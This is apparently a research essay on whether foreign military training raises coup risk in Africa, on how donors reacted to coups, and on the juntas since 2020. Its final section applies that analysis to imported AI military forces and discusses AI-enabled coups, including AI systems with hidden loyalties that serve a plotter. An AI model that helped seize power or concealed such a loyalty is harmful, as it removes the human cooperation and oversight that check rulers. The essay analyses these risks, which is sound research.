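Hearing the scenario weakened that support. US policy assumes that soldiers in this position will put human rights first and refuse the order. Joyce's soldiers became less willing to choose between the two rules and more concerned with cohesion, meaning loyalty to their unit, the army and its shared goals. The shift was stronger among those with more US training, who became less willing to put human rights first and lost more of their support for democratic norms.

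The experiment gives fairly good evidence that the scenario itself changed soldiers' answers. The evidence on US training is weaker because training was not assigned at random, so the better-trained soldiers may have differed in other ways, such as rank or years of service. They also started with more support for liberal norms, which left more room for that support to drop. All the soldiers were answering a hypothetical question, and Joyce says she is explaining shifts in their attitudes, not predicting particular acts of disobedience.

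Joyce's result fits well with the theory that coups succeed when soldiers avoid fighting each other. A soldier who values the army's unity above everything else might refuse to join a plot that seems likely to split it, but the same loyalty gives him a reason to go along once the plotters seem to be winning. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Joyce concludes that training can impart liberal norms but that donors should put more effort into the institutions that hold soldiers to them.

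### What trainees pick up abroad

Other surveys have examined whether foreign officers adopt American attitudes. Savage and Caverley cite a small survey of US trainees, by Taylor, that found little evidence of this. They also cite an internal National Defense University study in which students' opinion of human rights in their own countries fell significantly. The university might count that as a success, since the students had presumably learned to apply a higher standard, but it also means that a dictator's officers come home thinking less of him.

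Atkinson's survey of 244 foreign officers at the end of an exchange in the United States was more encouraging. According to Grewal (2022), in *Norm Diffusion through US Military Training in Tunisia*, she concluded that the exchange gave them a better opinion of the country and a greater understanding of its values. But officers may be at their most favourable just after spending months as guests, and they may understand American values without acting on them at home.

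Grewal proposes that trainees copy how American officers behave as well as learning what instructors teach them. US soldiers vote and increasingly identify with a party, and retired generals take senior government posts. French officers have stayed further from politics. Tunisia sends its officers for training almost exclusively to the United States and France, so he could compare officers from the same army who had observed different habits.

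He surveyed 72 retired senior officers in 2016 and 253 active and retired personnel online in 2018. In both surveys, those who had trained in the United States were more likely than those who had trained in France to think that serving soldiers should vote and that retired officers should be able to become president or defence minister. The two groups differed on the points where American and French practice differ, as we would expect if soldiers copy the country that trains them. The US-trained group was not more political in general.

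Officers who already held these opinions might have preferred to go to the United States. Grewal's interviews suggest this was not a large problem, because most officers had no choice of country and the few who did weren't thinking about relations between soldiers and politicians. Sample size is a bigger concern. Even if each group had been split evenly between the two countries, a gap would have needed to be about 23 percentage points in the first group, and about 12 in the second, to be statistically significant. It is therefore more reassuring that two surveys of different people gave the same result than either result would be alone.

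Grewal acknowledges that this does not mean US-trained Tunisians are more likely to stage a coup. A captain who wants to vote accepts that voters choose the government. The result matters more for the norms account, whose supporters usually assume that officers will learn only what is on the syllabus.

There is probably a limit to what classroom teaching can do. Savage mentions research on cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, which found that a sizeable minority reasoned about the military in political ways. If four years there don't fully instil an apolitical ethic in Americans, a few months in Georgia seem unlikely to instil one in a Malian trainee.

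Savage and Caverley have also tested part of their theory with a survey experiment in Armenia, which Savage describes in Cantin's collection. Members of the public thought less of officers who had trained in Russia, the United States or France than of officers who had trained only at home, although Savage and Caverley had expected foreign training to bring prestige. If prestige helps plotters in a country like Armenia, it must be prestige among other soldiers or the elite. This narrows the theory but does not refute it, since a plotter mostly needs to impress the officers who could stop him.

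### How plotters used their training

Histories are better than surveys at showing whether soldiers acted on what they gained from foreign training. Guinea's German-speaking plotters of 2008 and the US-trained officers behind the 1994 coup in The Gambia suggest that time abroad can help soldiers find accomplices they trust.

Officers may not need to spend that time abroad. Böhmelt and colleagues, whose work Savage discusses, found that countries with their own military academies also tend to have more coups. They give much the same explanation, that officers who study together form ties that later make it easier to act together. The Gambian plotters might have become close anyway in a small officer corps. The German language was the main thing Guinea's plotters gained from Germany that they couldn't have got at home.

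Prestige had its clearest effects in Mali and Burkina Faso, but in both countries the crisis was already under way. Malian soldiers were mutinying before Amadou Sanogo took charge of them in 2012, and Burkina Faso's president had fallen before Isaac Zida competed to replace him in 2014. US training may have determined who took power while contributing little to the crises themselves.

This distinction matters when comparing the cases with the country statistics. If another captain would have led the mutineers to the palace in Sanogo's place, his training made no difference to the number of coups, which is what Savage and Caverley measured. His training added a coup only if the mutiny would have ended without one under a less impressive leader. That is possible, since many mutinies end with a pay rise, but we can't tell from the historical record.

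The failed Gambian coup attempt of 2014 is the best documented use of professional skill. Lamin Sanneh, who wrote the plan, was in exile and working with a small group from the Gambian diaspora, so he no longer had the standing or daily contact with other soldiers that helped Sanogo. The failure is weak evidence that connections matter more than planning, because the US steps that let Senegal intercept the plotters might have defeated better-connected ones too.

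Foreign experience may also help officers after a coup, because a new junta benefits from knowing what donors like to hear. Savage and Caverley quote the scholar Abdoulaye Saine, who accused the officers behind the Gambia's 1994 coup of borrowing the vocabulary of the IMF and the World Bank to promise probity and transparency. Officers could also learn that vocabulary from a newspaper, so this is weak evidence that the training itself mattered.

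These histories can show that a plotter used his training and roughly what he used it for, but not how often training leads to plots, because nobody writes the history of an officer who came back from training in Georgia, served for twenty years and retired. The Intercept, a US news site, has counted nine coup attempts by US-trained officers in five West African countries. To learn anything about risk from that count, a researcher would also need to know how many US-trained officers didn't plot.

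A history of a coup plot cannot show whether foreign-trained officers were more likely to join it unless it also gives the number of officers who trained abroad. Suppose that ten of an army's 1,000 officers plot a coup, and three of the ten trained abroad. If 100 officers in the army trained abroad, 3 percent of them plotted, compared with 0.8 percent of the rest, and training appears to raise the risk. If 300 trained abroad, the rate is 1 percent in both groups, and training appears to make no difference.

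### Favoured units and the attempt in Benin

A more recent argument is about which soldiers receive training. On 7 December 2025, members of Benin's Special Forces Group seized the national television station in Cotonou, tried to detain President Patrice Talon and took senior officers hostage. At least one civilian died. Loyal troops put down the attempt within hours, with help from Nigerian airstrikes and ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc.

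Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes (2026), in *African Coups and the Elite-Forces Trap*, blame a style of counterterrorism for coup attempts by elite units. A government facing jihadist attacks builds up a small unit that can move fast and hit hard, and foreign partners prefer to support it because it produces results. The unit receives the best equipment and training, while ordinary regiments and the defence ministry fall behind. It also does most of the fighting and takes most of the losses, which brings its members closer together and makes them resent politicians. Eventually nobody else in the country can easily stop the unit, and its members may come to see themselves as the state's real protectors.

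They find the same pattern elsewhere in the region. Combat units with foreign training led Mali's coups of 2020 and 2021, and officers from counterterrorism formations overthrew two governments in Burkina Faso in 2022. Guinea's special forces took power in 2021 after the government had promoted them quickly and celebrated them publicly. In Niger, the presidential guard, whose job was to prevent a coup, led one in 2023.

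Savage and Caverley argue that training strengthens the army against the ruler, while Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes are more worried that it strengthens one part of the army against the rest. On the latter view, spreading the same training evenly across the army should make a coup less likely, because more soldiers would be able to resist one. Savage and Caverley's theory gives much less reason to expect that.

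Benin is a fairly poor test of US training in particular. Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes acknowledge that US security aid to the country was limited compared with aid to some of its neighbours. There were also many other reasons for a coup. The electoral commission had disqualified the main opposition candidate for president in October, and parliament had voted to extend the presidential term from five years to seven in November. Troops in the north were dying in jihadist attacks, and Pascal Tigri, the lieutenant colonel identified as the ringleader, openly criticised the government's handling of the war.

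Their wider evidence has a weakness common in histories, since every country on the list had a coup or an attempt. Many governments have elite units, so the argument needs a comparison with similar states whose special forces did not take part in a coup, ideally one that measures how far the best unit is ahead of the rest of the army. Until someone makes that comparison, the trap is a plausible account of how recent coups happened, but any estimate of how much elite units add to the risk is a guess.

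Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes recommend that Washington shift money from tactical courses to professional education, including classes on relations between soldiers and civilians. However, IMET already spends more on professional military education than on anything else, and McLauchlin and colleagues linked coups to IMET but not to US training in general, much of which is tactical. Their data don't record whether trainees belonged to a privileged unit, so the elite-forces argument could still be right. Even so, anyone who wants to replace tactical courses with more education should explain why the results would be better than IMET's.

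### Jordan

Jordan has received a great deal of foreign military training and has many of the features that usually go with coups, yet it has had no military coup attempt for half a century. The George Mason dissertation *Impact of Foreign Military Education and Training on Coups* therefore includes it as a case study. The dissertation attributes the lack of attempts to the country's demographics and to the Royal Court's skill in managing competing interests, and concludes that even massive amounts of training did not materially affect soldiers' decisions about coups.

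At a yearly risk of 1 percent, a country has about a 61 percent chance of going fifty years without a coup attempt. If training doubled the risk to 2 percent, as Savage estimates for the average case, the chance would still be about 36 percent. Jordan's fifty years without an attempt therefore fit the lower risk somewhat better, but would not be unusual at either.

The argument is stronger if Jordan's other problems should have made it riskier than average. With a 4 percent risk of a coup attempt each year, the chance of fifty years without one is only about 13 percent, so something was probably holding the risk down. The dissertation's evidence points to patronage, meaning jobs, money and favours for people whose loyalty the court needs. According to the dissertation, patronage is more effective than splitting the armed forces into rival units.

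That still doesn't show that the training was harmless. It might have made Jordanian officers more capable of a coup while the court gave them enough reasons not to want one, and the country would have looked just as calm. If so, part of the cost of foreign training is what the court spends to keep officers loyal, which wouldn't show up in a study of coup attempts. A poorer ruler who accepted the same training might not be able to afford that spending.

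## What donors did after coups, and what followed

Western governments and African organisations have rules against coups, but the rules leave officials a lot of discretion. The consequences for each junta have therefore depended on how much its donors wanted to apply the rules.

### The American rule

In the act that funds foreign aid each year, Congress bars most direct aid to a government after a military coup or decree removes an elected head of government. The ban lasts until an elected government takes office again, and it doesn't apply to a coup against a dictator. It is now section 7008 of the act. Goemans and Marinov cite it as section 508 of a 1997 act, but Congress had passed earlier versions in the 1980s.

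US officials can avoid the aid cut-off by not calling an event a coup. When Egypt's army removed Mohamed Morsi, an elected president, in 2013, the United States never called it a coup and kept working with the new rulers. It withheld some weapons for a while, but it did so by choice and could release them whenever it wanted.

The other way to avoid cutting off aid is a waiver on national security grounds, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026), a guide for US policymakers. The guide also supports some delay in declaring a coup, because a declaration made while the outcome is still in doubt can help the plotters by treating them as the winners. But waiting too long suggests that Washington accepts what they did. After Niger's coup of July 2023, the United States waited until October to make the declaration.

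This discretion weakens the rule as a deterrent. A plotter who sees an even chance that Washington will cut off aid should weigh only half of that aid against the gains from a coup, and an officer in a country with an important US base might reasonably think a cutoff less likely.

### European and African rules

The European Union made a comparable commitment in 1991. Goemans and Marinov list aid suspensions after coups in Haiti in 1991, Burundi in 1993, Niger in 1996 and Pakistan in 1999, among others. Under the Cotonou Agreement, which governed EU relations with African, Caribbean and Pacific states from 2000, the EU first held talks with the new rulers. It could then suspend aid and restore it in steps as they kept to an agreed timetable. This gave a junta more reason to cooperate early than the US clause does, because some aid could return before an elected government took office.

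The African Union's main penalty is suspension from membership, since it is not a donor on this scale. Its rules are stricter than the donors' in one respect, because its charter on democracy, adopted in 2007, bars coup-makers from standing in the election that restores constitutional rule.

Coup plotters have little reason to believe the African Union will enforce its bar on coup leaders standing in elections. It suspended Egypt in 2013 but readmitted it in 2014, shortly after Abdel-Fattah el-Sisi, the general who had led the coup, won the presidency. It never suspended Chad after Mahamat Déby took power in 2021, and he won an election three years later.

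### Niger in 1999 and Guinea-Bissau in 2003

Niger shows how aid conditions are supposed to work. In April 1999, soldiers of the presidential guard killed President Ibrahim Baré Maïnassara, and their commander, Major Daouda Malam Wanké, took over. Foreign aid paid for about 80 percent of the government's operating budget. Wanké assured the European Union that elections would come soon and asked it for money. Niger voted that autumn, and Wanké handed power to the winner, Mamadou Tandja. By then, a new constitution had granted the coup-makers an amnesty.

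In the two-stage model, Wanké had little chance of ruling for long without donors (a low b), and the amnesty made an election safer for him (a higher m). In Niger's previous coup, Baré seized power in 1996, lost European aid, and held a presidential election within six months. He ran in it, dissolved the electoral commission during the voting, and was declared the winner. Niger was poor and dependent on donors after both coups, so dependence can explain why both men held elections quickly but not why only Wanké left office.

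Goemans and Marinov count Guinea-Bissau's coup of September 2003 as a similar case. The army removed Kumba Ialá, an elected president who had repeatedly postponed parliamentary elections and whose government owed civil servants months of pay. The officers installed a civilian interim president, and the country elected a parliament in 2004 and a president in 2005.

João Bernardo Vieira, who had first come to power through a coup in 1980, won Guinea-Bissau's 2005 presidential election. Donors got the elections they had asked for, but the army remained involved in politics. Soldiers murdered Vieira in 2009, and the army staged another coup in 2012.

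Both cases show that new rulers took donors seriously enough to approach them almost at once. Neither proves that aid changed the outcome, because officers who wanted to remove a bad president and then give up power would also have promised elections and asked for money, whether or not donors insisted.

### Tansey's critique

In a post for Oxford University Press, *Contrary to recent reports, coups are not a catalyst for democracy*, the political scientist Oisín Tansey disputes the optimistic view that coups promote democracy. He accepts that elections have followed coups more often since the Cold War and that Western conditions help explain the change. His examples include Cambodia, which held elections a year after its 1997 coup; Fiji, which held them in 2001 after a coup in 2000; and Honduras, which held them within months of its 2009 coup.

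Tansey first objects that a ruler can use an election to strengthen his hold on power. Hun Sen, for example, carried out the 1997 coup in Cambodia, then won the vote and remained prime minister until 2023. Tansey also uses the Polity index, which rates governments on a 21-point scale from full autocracy to full democracy. Across all countries with coups since 1991, the average score rose by less than one point in five years.

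That average supports him but could hide very different outcomes. For example, if a quarter of the countries gained eight points and the rest lost one and a half (invented figures), the average gain would be about 0.9. The average also combines coups against dictators, where the score has little room to fall, with coups against democracies, where it has little room to rise. And we can't tell from it what would have happened without donor pressure. If coups would otherwise have made countries less democratic, a small gain might be a success.

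He also objects that some foreign governments that say they support democracy ignore a coup in an allied country, while others openly help the new rulers. Saudi Arabia quickly applauded Morsi's removal. It and other Gulf states offered Egypt $12 billion, about eight times what the country normally received from the United States in a year, so Washington could have stopped all its aid without leaving the new government short of money.

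A rough formula helps to separate the things that donor pressure depends on. Let d be Western aid as a share of GDP, e the share of it that donors actually withhold, and r the share of the loss that another patron replaces. The country's net loss is then

L = d × e × (1 − r).

In Goemans and Marinov's data, aid averages 9.3 percent of GDP and falls by an average of 20 percent after later coups. At those averages, a country loses about 1.9 percent of GDP if nobody replaces the money, and 0.9 percent if a patron covers half of it. The loss is aid's share of GDP multiplied by the fraction donors cut and the fraction nobody replaces, so the pressure disappears if the country receives no aid, if donors don't enforce their conditions or if someone else replaces all the money. Egypt's patrons gave it more than donors cut.

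### The defenders' reply

Goemans and Marinov don't claim that donors treat every country alike, so a few exceptions such as Egypt are compatible with their argument. They could also say that donors didn't apply conditions to Egypt, so the case is poor evidence about the effects of conditions.

Their best evidence on the quality of elections is that coup leaders were out of power after roughly three-quarters of the post-Cold War votes. They add that a comparison with democratization datasets confirmed that a competitive election was a major liberalizing step, though their working paper doesn't report the details. Their conclusion could be true even if Tansey's average is right, because that average includes countries whose juntas never held a vote.

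The reply is less convincing about exceptions, because a plotter who expects to be the next exception won't be deterred, and recent coups have given him more examples.

### The juntas since 2020

The table covers seven African countries where soldiers have taken power since 2020, as things stood in late November 2026.

| Country | Coup | First promised vote | By late November 2026 | Main outside backer | Did the coup leader stand? |
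|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | August 2020, May 2021 | February 2022 | No vote; Goïta has a renewable five-year term | Russia | No vote |
| Burkina Faso | January and September 2022 | Mid-2024 | No vote; transition extended to 2029 | Russia | No vote |
| Niger | July 2023 | 2026 | No vote; junta announced a delay in 2025 | Russia | No vote |
| Guinea | September 2021 | End of 2024 | Voted in December 2025 | No single patron; Chinese and other mining investors matter | Yes, and won |
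| Gabon | August 2023 | August 2025 | Voted early, in April 2025 | France | Yes, and won |
| Madagascar | October 2025 | 2027 | Referendum to come first; presidential vote in 2027 in doubt | None clear | No vote yet |
| Guinea-Bissau | November 2025 | December 2026 | Junta moved the vote to November 2028 | None clear | No vote yet |

The three Sahel juntas have strayed furthest from their promises. All three have dissolved their countries' political parties, according to Global Voices' *من يحق له التحدث باسم الشعب؟* (2026), an Arabic-language report on protest in the region. Mali's junta did so in May 2025, and two months later its leader, Assimi Goïta, received a five-year term that he can renew as often as "necessary". In Burkina Faso, Captain Ibrahim Traoré promised elections by June 2024 but later extended the transition to 2029. In April 2026 he told people to forget about democracy,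 according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso's Cancelled Democracy* (2026).

Guinea-Bissau's army took power three days after a general election, before officials had announced the result. Its one-year transition should have ended with a vote on 6 December 2026, according to Africanews' *Guinea-Bissau delays elections for two years to 2028*. On the first anniversary of the coup, the junta postponed the vote by two years, saying it lacked the technical, material and financial means for credible elections. Yet it had held a referendum in August that expanded the president's powers, Sambu (2026) reports in *Guinea-Bissau’s military junta postpones elections until 2028*. It had also barred the ousted president, Umaro Sissoco Embaló, who wanted to stand, from returning to the country.

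Madagascar's rulers still officially plan to hold a constitutional referendum between May and July 2027 and a presidential election before the end of that year. But the churches running the national consultation expect to publish its conclusions only after May, nobody has written the constitution, and the draft needs three-quarters of the votes in parliament before it can go to the public. The Rio Times' *Madagascar May Hold Only One Vote in 2027* (2026) sets out these steps, which make holding both votes that year look ambitious.

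These seven cases differ less from the 1990s than the Sahel alone would suggest. If current timetables hold, Gabon, Guinea, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau will all have voted within five years of their coups. That is 57 percent of the cases, compared with the 74 percent Goemans and Marinov found for 1991 to 2004. Even if the true rate were still 74 percent, a result at least this low would occur by chance about one time in four. But timetables tend to slip, so 57 percent is probably too high.

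### Coup leaders on the ballot

The bigger change is that coup leaders are now winning these elections. Brice Oligui Nguema won Gabon's with about 95 percent of the vote, and Mamadi Doumbouya won Guinea's with about 87 percent. If coup leaders still kept power after only 24 percent of such elections, as in Goemans and Marinov's post-Cold War data, the chance of two such results in a row would be about 6 percent. Chad's coup leader also won in 2024, and the chance of three in a row would be just over 1 percent, though three elections are a very small sample.

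Guinea's junta had barred its own members from standing for election. Voters approved a new constitution in September 2025 that dropped the restriction, and Doumbouya's best-known rivals were in exile during the presidential election three months later. More than one candidate ran and the presidency was formally at stake, so the election might well qualify for a dataset of competitive elections.

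Gabon held its election four months early. It produces oil and needs little aid, so it had no obvious reason to hurry to please donors, but its leader had a reason to hold the election while he was popular. As in the two-stage model, demanding an election can't deter a coup plotter who expects to win it.

The African Union's charter should have prevented both candidacies, but the Union lifted Gabon's suspension within weeks of Oligui Nguema's victory, much as it had done with Egypt. Eurasia Review's *Africa*, an article on juntas' broken promises, reports that experts still want coup leaders barred from later elections. African Union members are already subject to such a rule, but to enforce it the Union would have to keep a country suspended after its coup leader won.

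### What Russia offers

Traoré's government turned from France to Russia within a few months. It told about 400 French special forces soldiers to leave and ended a 1961 military assistance agreement. Russia reopened its embassy in Burkina Faso in December 2023, and the two countries signed an agreement on their wider relationship in February 2026. In June 2026 Burkina Faso broke off diplomatic relations with France, according to la diaria's *Burkina Faso en revolución* (2026).

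Russia gives little of the development aid that Western donors provide, so r in the formula is probably well below 1 in the Sahel. Russia helps juntas mainly through military support. Mali officially acknowledges the presence of Africa Corps, a force under the Russian defence ministry, and a 2025 agreement covers training, equipment and operational support. In August 2026, Russian forces helped Niger's junta defeat a mutiny that targeted the presidential palace, the airport and state television.

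This kind of help affects both stages of the model by making it easier for a ruler to stay in office without elections and by lowering the next plotter's chance of success. Western donors in the 1990s could threaten a junta's budget but seldom offered to protect the junta from its own soldiers. An officer who fears prison or death if he loses power may value that protection more than aid for a road project.

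Russia is still an imperfect patron. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Au Kremlin, le Mali veut accéder aux renseignements et aux outils* (2026) reports that Goïta asked Vladimir Putin for shared intelligence and surveillance equipment when they met on 30 October 2026, but that they announced no agreement. A commentary on allAfrica in February argued that Russia was putting the war in Ukraine ahead of its West African partners, and that the three juntas were turning back to Washington because they feared being overrun by jihadists. If so, the United States had some leverage in 2026 and had to decide what to ask for.

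### The change in US policy

In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled most of the programmes run by USAID, the main US development agency, and closed the agency itself. The cuts hit elected governments as well as juntas, so they gave juntas no particular reason to hold elections. A donor can put pressure on a junta only by giving more aid if it holds an election than if it doesn't, and general cuts leave less aid to offer or withhold.

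The administration also changed what it asked for. Massad Boulos, the senior adviser for Africa, said in 2025 that "our policy is not to interfere in the internal affairs of other countries". That December, a US general raised the possibility of limited intelligence sharing with the Sahel juntas. Nick Checker, head of the State Department's Africa bureau, then travelled to Mali to express respect for its sovereignty and move past what the department called policy missteps.

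The United States also lifted sanctions on Malian officials in early 2026. It had imposed them in 2023 over the officials' links with the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary company that Africa Corps largely replaced. The sanctions weren't directly tied to elections, but the United States could have offered to lift them in exchange for elections.

Elimian (2026), in *Debatable*, collected statements from both sides. Checker says that lecturing on democratic norms doesn't work in the Sahel, and that normal relations keep a credible transition possible later. J. Peter Pham, a former US envoy to the region, goes further and blames the Biden administration's disapproval for opening Mali to Wagner and for the loss of two US airbases in Niger. He argues that the juntas are popular at home, that the United States needs their cooperation to watch terrorist groups, and that Russia's failure to provide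 security gives Washington an opportunity.

Pham is probably right that pressure becomes less useful when a junta can turn to someone else. His account of the cause is less convincing, because the juntas' main quarrel was with France, and years of failed counterinsurgency would have caused anger even if US diplomats had been more polite. His argument also supports engaging with the juntas more than it supports doing so without conditions. If Russia is failing them, they need American help more, and Washington can ask for more in return.

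Alexander Noyes, the Brookings fellow who co-wrote the argument about elite forces, agrees that the United States should talk to the juntas, but wants to require a return to civilian rule before any security assistance or real rapprochement. He also wants penalties for elected leaders who rig votes or overstay their terms, since such abuses often lead to coups. The Council on Foreign Relations guide similarly recommends engaging rulers who have consolidated power, with benchmarks and clear conditions for restoring cooperation.

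Noyes doesn't say what Washington should do if the juntas refuse. Traoré has publicly rejected democracy, so a firm prerequisite would probably mean no security assistance for Burkina Faso for years. That might still be worthwhile as a warning to officers elsewhere, but the benefit is hard to measure, and Washington would lose intelligence immediately.

Thurston, in *It's Not the Right Time for the U.S. to Restart "Security Cooperation"*, doubts that the assistance is worth giving even if the juntas accept conditions. He was responding in July 2026 to calls for renewed cooperation, including a suggestion by two Crisis Group analysts that Washington might eventually waive the aid restrictions for Mali one programme at a time. Thurston has four reasons for waiting:

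- The governments are highly repressive, and security cooperation would give them more legitimacy than ordinary diplomacy does.
- The proposals repeat earlier programmes, under which violence got worse.
- Battlefield defeats helped cause the last round of coups and could cause another.
- Jihadists and rebels are gaining ground, and more equipment would encourage governments to continue a failing war instead of looking for a political settlement.

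He also objects that foreign help changes the balance of power within an army, which is close to the elite-forces argument. His second point is the strongest, because supporters of renewed aid should be able to say what they would do differently. His fourth is less certain, because a government that expects to lose may negotiate but may also collapse first.

### What remains of the 1990s conditions

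Many countries at risk of coups still depend on outside money. Before the 2023 coup, foreign aid covered about 40 percent of Niger's budget, half the share that Goemans and Marinov give for 1999. Donors suspended much of it, and ECOWAS closed borders and threatened to invade. The junta cut its budget sharply and stayed in power. Africtelegraph's *Guinée-Bissau : la transition militaire prolongée jusqu'en 2028* calls the ECOWAS sanctions a plain failure. Niger's dependence on aid and fairly serious enforcement were not enough to force the junta out once it had another patron and could present foreign pressure as an attack on the nation.

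Western donors now have a rival patron in the Sahel, Russia, and juntas elsewhere know it. If Western officials fear that a government might sign an agreement with Moscow, they have a reason to treat it leniently, even if it hasn't signed anything.

Guinea-Bissau's experience suggests that the rival patron is only part of the explanation. In 2003 its officers installed a civilian, and the country voted for a parliament within about six months. The officers of 2025 have put off the vote until three years after their coup, although they have no obvious foreign sponsor to replace Western aid. Money from cocaine bound for Europe could have made them less dependent on aid, but the country was already becoming a transit point for the drug in the 2000s. A likelier explanation is that they expect little punishment, since they had watched their neighbours break similar promises and then receive visits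 from US officials.

Willingness to enforce is therefore the condition that has weakened most widely. The United States no longer requires elections in return for better relations. ECOWAS held its first official ministerial meeting with the three Sahel states in October 2026, and the joint statement, reposted by kolaking in *Sahel states restart dialogue with ECOWAS*, stressed good neighbourliness and respect for sovereignty. *Burkina Faso : l'Union africaine exhorte à la tenue d'élections* (Amoussou, 2026) reports that the chair of the African Union Commission called for elections in Burkina Faso when he visited in July, but only after the transition. The European Union still has its political clauses and could use them in Guinea-Bissau, where it pays for access to fishing waters.

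Madagascar may be the best test of whether aid conditions can still work. It is poor, its junta still says it will hold elections in 2027, and officials have given a written timetable to the Southern African Development Community, the regional bloc. Envoys from the bloc, the United Nations and the African Union have expressed concern about the delays, according to allAfrica's *Madagascar*. None of them provides most of the country's aid, so their concern will matter mainly if the larger donors are prepared to withhold money should the junta miss the election date.

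## What the training findings imply for AI forces supplied from abroad

None of the coup datasets includes a coup by an AI force, or by people using one. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) describes today's military AI as mostly helping people combine data, choose targets and make plans. Any claim about coups and AI forces therefore has to rest on the mechanism proposed for human officers. That mechanism, the human capital account, may be wrong about officers, and even if it's right about them, it may not apply to AI.

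It is still a good place to start because it specifies what training gives a plotter: competence, protection from punishment, prestige and friends he can trust. Each has some counterpart in an AI force, though not necessarily one held by the same people.

### Where each part of human capital goes

A captain who learns to run a small unit well keeps that skill wherever the army posts him, and he can use it for or against the president. An AI system's competence, by contrast, is available to whoever can give it orders that it will carry out. If the president transfers that authority from the army to his own guard, the army loses the competence and the guard gains it the same day, as would happen if he transferred a tank.

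Tanks rarely decide coups. An AI force would be far more useful to a plotter because it could hold the palace, plan the operation and track the movements of anyone likely to resist.

An AI force may also be more fungible than training. If a donated system does the work of 3,000 soldiers, the president can spend their pay on his guard instead, which should make him safer from a coup by Savage and Caverley's reasoning.

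A ruler with few trained officers finds it hard to punish them, and one who relies on an AI force has the same problem with a supplier he can't replace. A president who suspects a foreign company of helping his rivals may have to keep paying it, because without its systems he would have hardly any army. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* uses the term "supplier boundary control" for the wider problem that a vendor's policies, updates or withdrawal can change what a state's armed forces are able to do. Guidance for public buyers increasingly recommends securing the right to return to an earlier version of a system and testing new versions before use. These measures should help against a bad update, but a poor state may lack the staff to run the tests.

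Local operators may still have the older kind of protection, which comes from being hard to replace. If only twelve officers in the country can run the system, the president will hesitate to arrest any of them, much as Thailand took the Young Turks back into its army.

Personal ties should matter less in an AI force than in a human one, because copies of one model can act alike without them. A plotter who controls an AI force might therefore need only two or three human partners, which would lower the risk of betrayal. Suppose each human accomplice has a 5 percent chance (an invented figure) of informing on the plotter, independently of the others. The chance that nobody informs is then about 81 percent with four accomplices, 36 percent with twenty and 8 percent with fifty. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use their own AI systems internally, similarly contrasts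 the many conspirators of a traditional coup with the small group that could carry out one with AI.

That similarity can also work against him. If the model reliably refuses to help with a coup, every copy will refuse, and he can't look for a more willing one as he might among human officers.

Prestige still matters as long as police, civil servants and the remaining soldiers have to decide whom to obey. An officer who visibly commanded a foreign AI system would have much more direct access to outside power than Amadou Sanogo's Marine Corps pin suggested he had.

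### One country, three purchases

Officers keep the human capital they gain from a training course, but the equivalent capabilities of an AI system belong to whoever controls access to it. That could be the ruler, a group of officers or the supplier, and whether the system is predicted to make coups more or less likely depends on which of them has control.

A hypothetical poor republic has an insurgency in the north, an army of 8,000 and an elected president in his last permitted term. It buys a foreign AI force that takes over most patrols, surveillance and staff planning. In the two-stage model, an officer attempts a coup if aV > s, where a is his chance of success, V is what a successful coup is worth to him and s is what loyalty is worth to him. If s = 0.3 and V = 0.8, he needs a chance of success above 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. All the numbers are invented.

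| Who controls access | Officers' chance of success (a) | Value of an attempt (aV) | What the officers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI force yet | 0.35 | 0.28 | Stay loyal |
| President's office | 0.10 | 0.08 | Stay loyal |
| General staff | 0.70 | 0.56 | Attempt a coup |
| Supplier | 0.10 to 0.70 | 0.08 to 0.56 | Depends on whom they expect the supplier to help |

If only the president's office can command the AI force, officers have almost no chance against it. But the president can now ignore his term limit without asking soldiers to back him. That would be a self-coup, in which a sitting leader illegally takes additional powers. Powell and Thyne's list covers attempts to unseat the chief executive, so a researcher using it would count no coups in that country.

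The risk of a coup could be highest in the months before delivery. The officers know that their chance of success will soon drop from 0.35 to 0.10 and that most of their jobs will be cut. If this lowers the value of staying loyal from 0.3 to 0.2, an immediate attempt, worth 0.28, becomes the better option. The purchase could therefore raise the risk of a coup this year but lower it for many years afterwards.

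If the general staff controls access to the AI forces, the officers' chance of carrying out a coup doubles. This is a stronger form of what the human capital account predicts, because the generals gain the competence of a whole force and need to persuade fewer people. If a single special unit controls access, the result is an extreme version of the elite-forces problem in West Africa.

The supplier's case depends on what the officers expect. Let p be the chance that the supplier would let them use the force, and suppose that otherwise it defends the president. Their chance of success is then

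a = 0.7p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.6p,

which exceeds 0.375 once p is above about 0.46. Below that, a foreign supplier protects the president from his army. Above it, the supplier makes a coup likely, and the officers will probably try to find out its views in advance. A supplier might also stop the force from acting for either side, and it might have a favourite of its own.

A president may well insist on a contract that gives him sole authority over access, but a few engineers on the general staff could still be the only people able to operate the system. He may also depend on his generals to tell him what to buy. One compromise would be to require approval from both the president's office and the general staff before the force operates in the capital. Neither could then use it alone to take power, but a disloyal general could block its use while other soldiers marched on the palace.

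Researchers who later study AI forces with country statistics will need to record who controlled access. A single variable for whether a country had such a force would combine all three cases, and the average effect could be close to zero if the individual effects were large but ran in opposite directions.

### What has been written on AI-enabled coups

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research institute Forethought, makes the most direct case for worrying about such coups. It begins by noting that anyone who wants to seize power has so far needed many other people to cooperate, then describes three ways advanced AI could remove that need. Episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), an interview with Davidson, also begins with how people stage coups without AI.

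- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- A few people in a government or an AI company could have exclusive access to capabilities, such as planning or hacking, that nobody else can match.
- A system could have a hidden loyalty, meaning that it appears to serve its owner but would serve someone else when it mattered.

Open loyalty, exclusive access and hidden loyalty correspond only roughly to the three purchases. Open loyalty to the leader fits the case where the president holds access. Exclusive access could help any of the three holders. Hidden loyalty is mainly a problem with suppliers, because it would make the table wrong about who holds access. The president might think he had bought the safe version when someone at the company had final control.

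Davidson and his co-authors focus mostly on countries that develop the most advanced AI, where the plotters might be the head of state or the head of a company. A country that imports its AI force would probably find it harder to detect a hidden loyalty, since it has fewer specialists and less information about how the supplier built the system. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. This is much like coup-proofing with rival security forces and has a similar drawback, since a poor country may struggle to run even one such system well.

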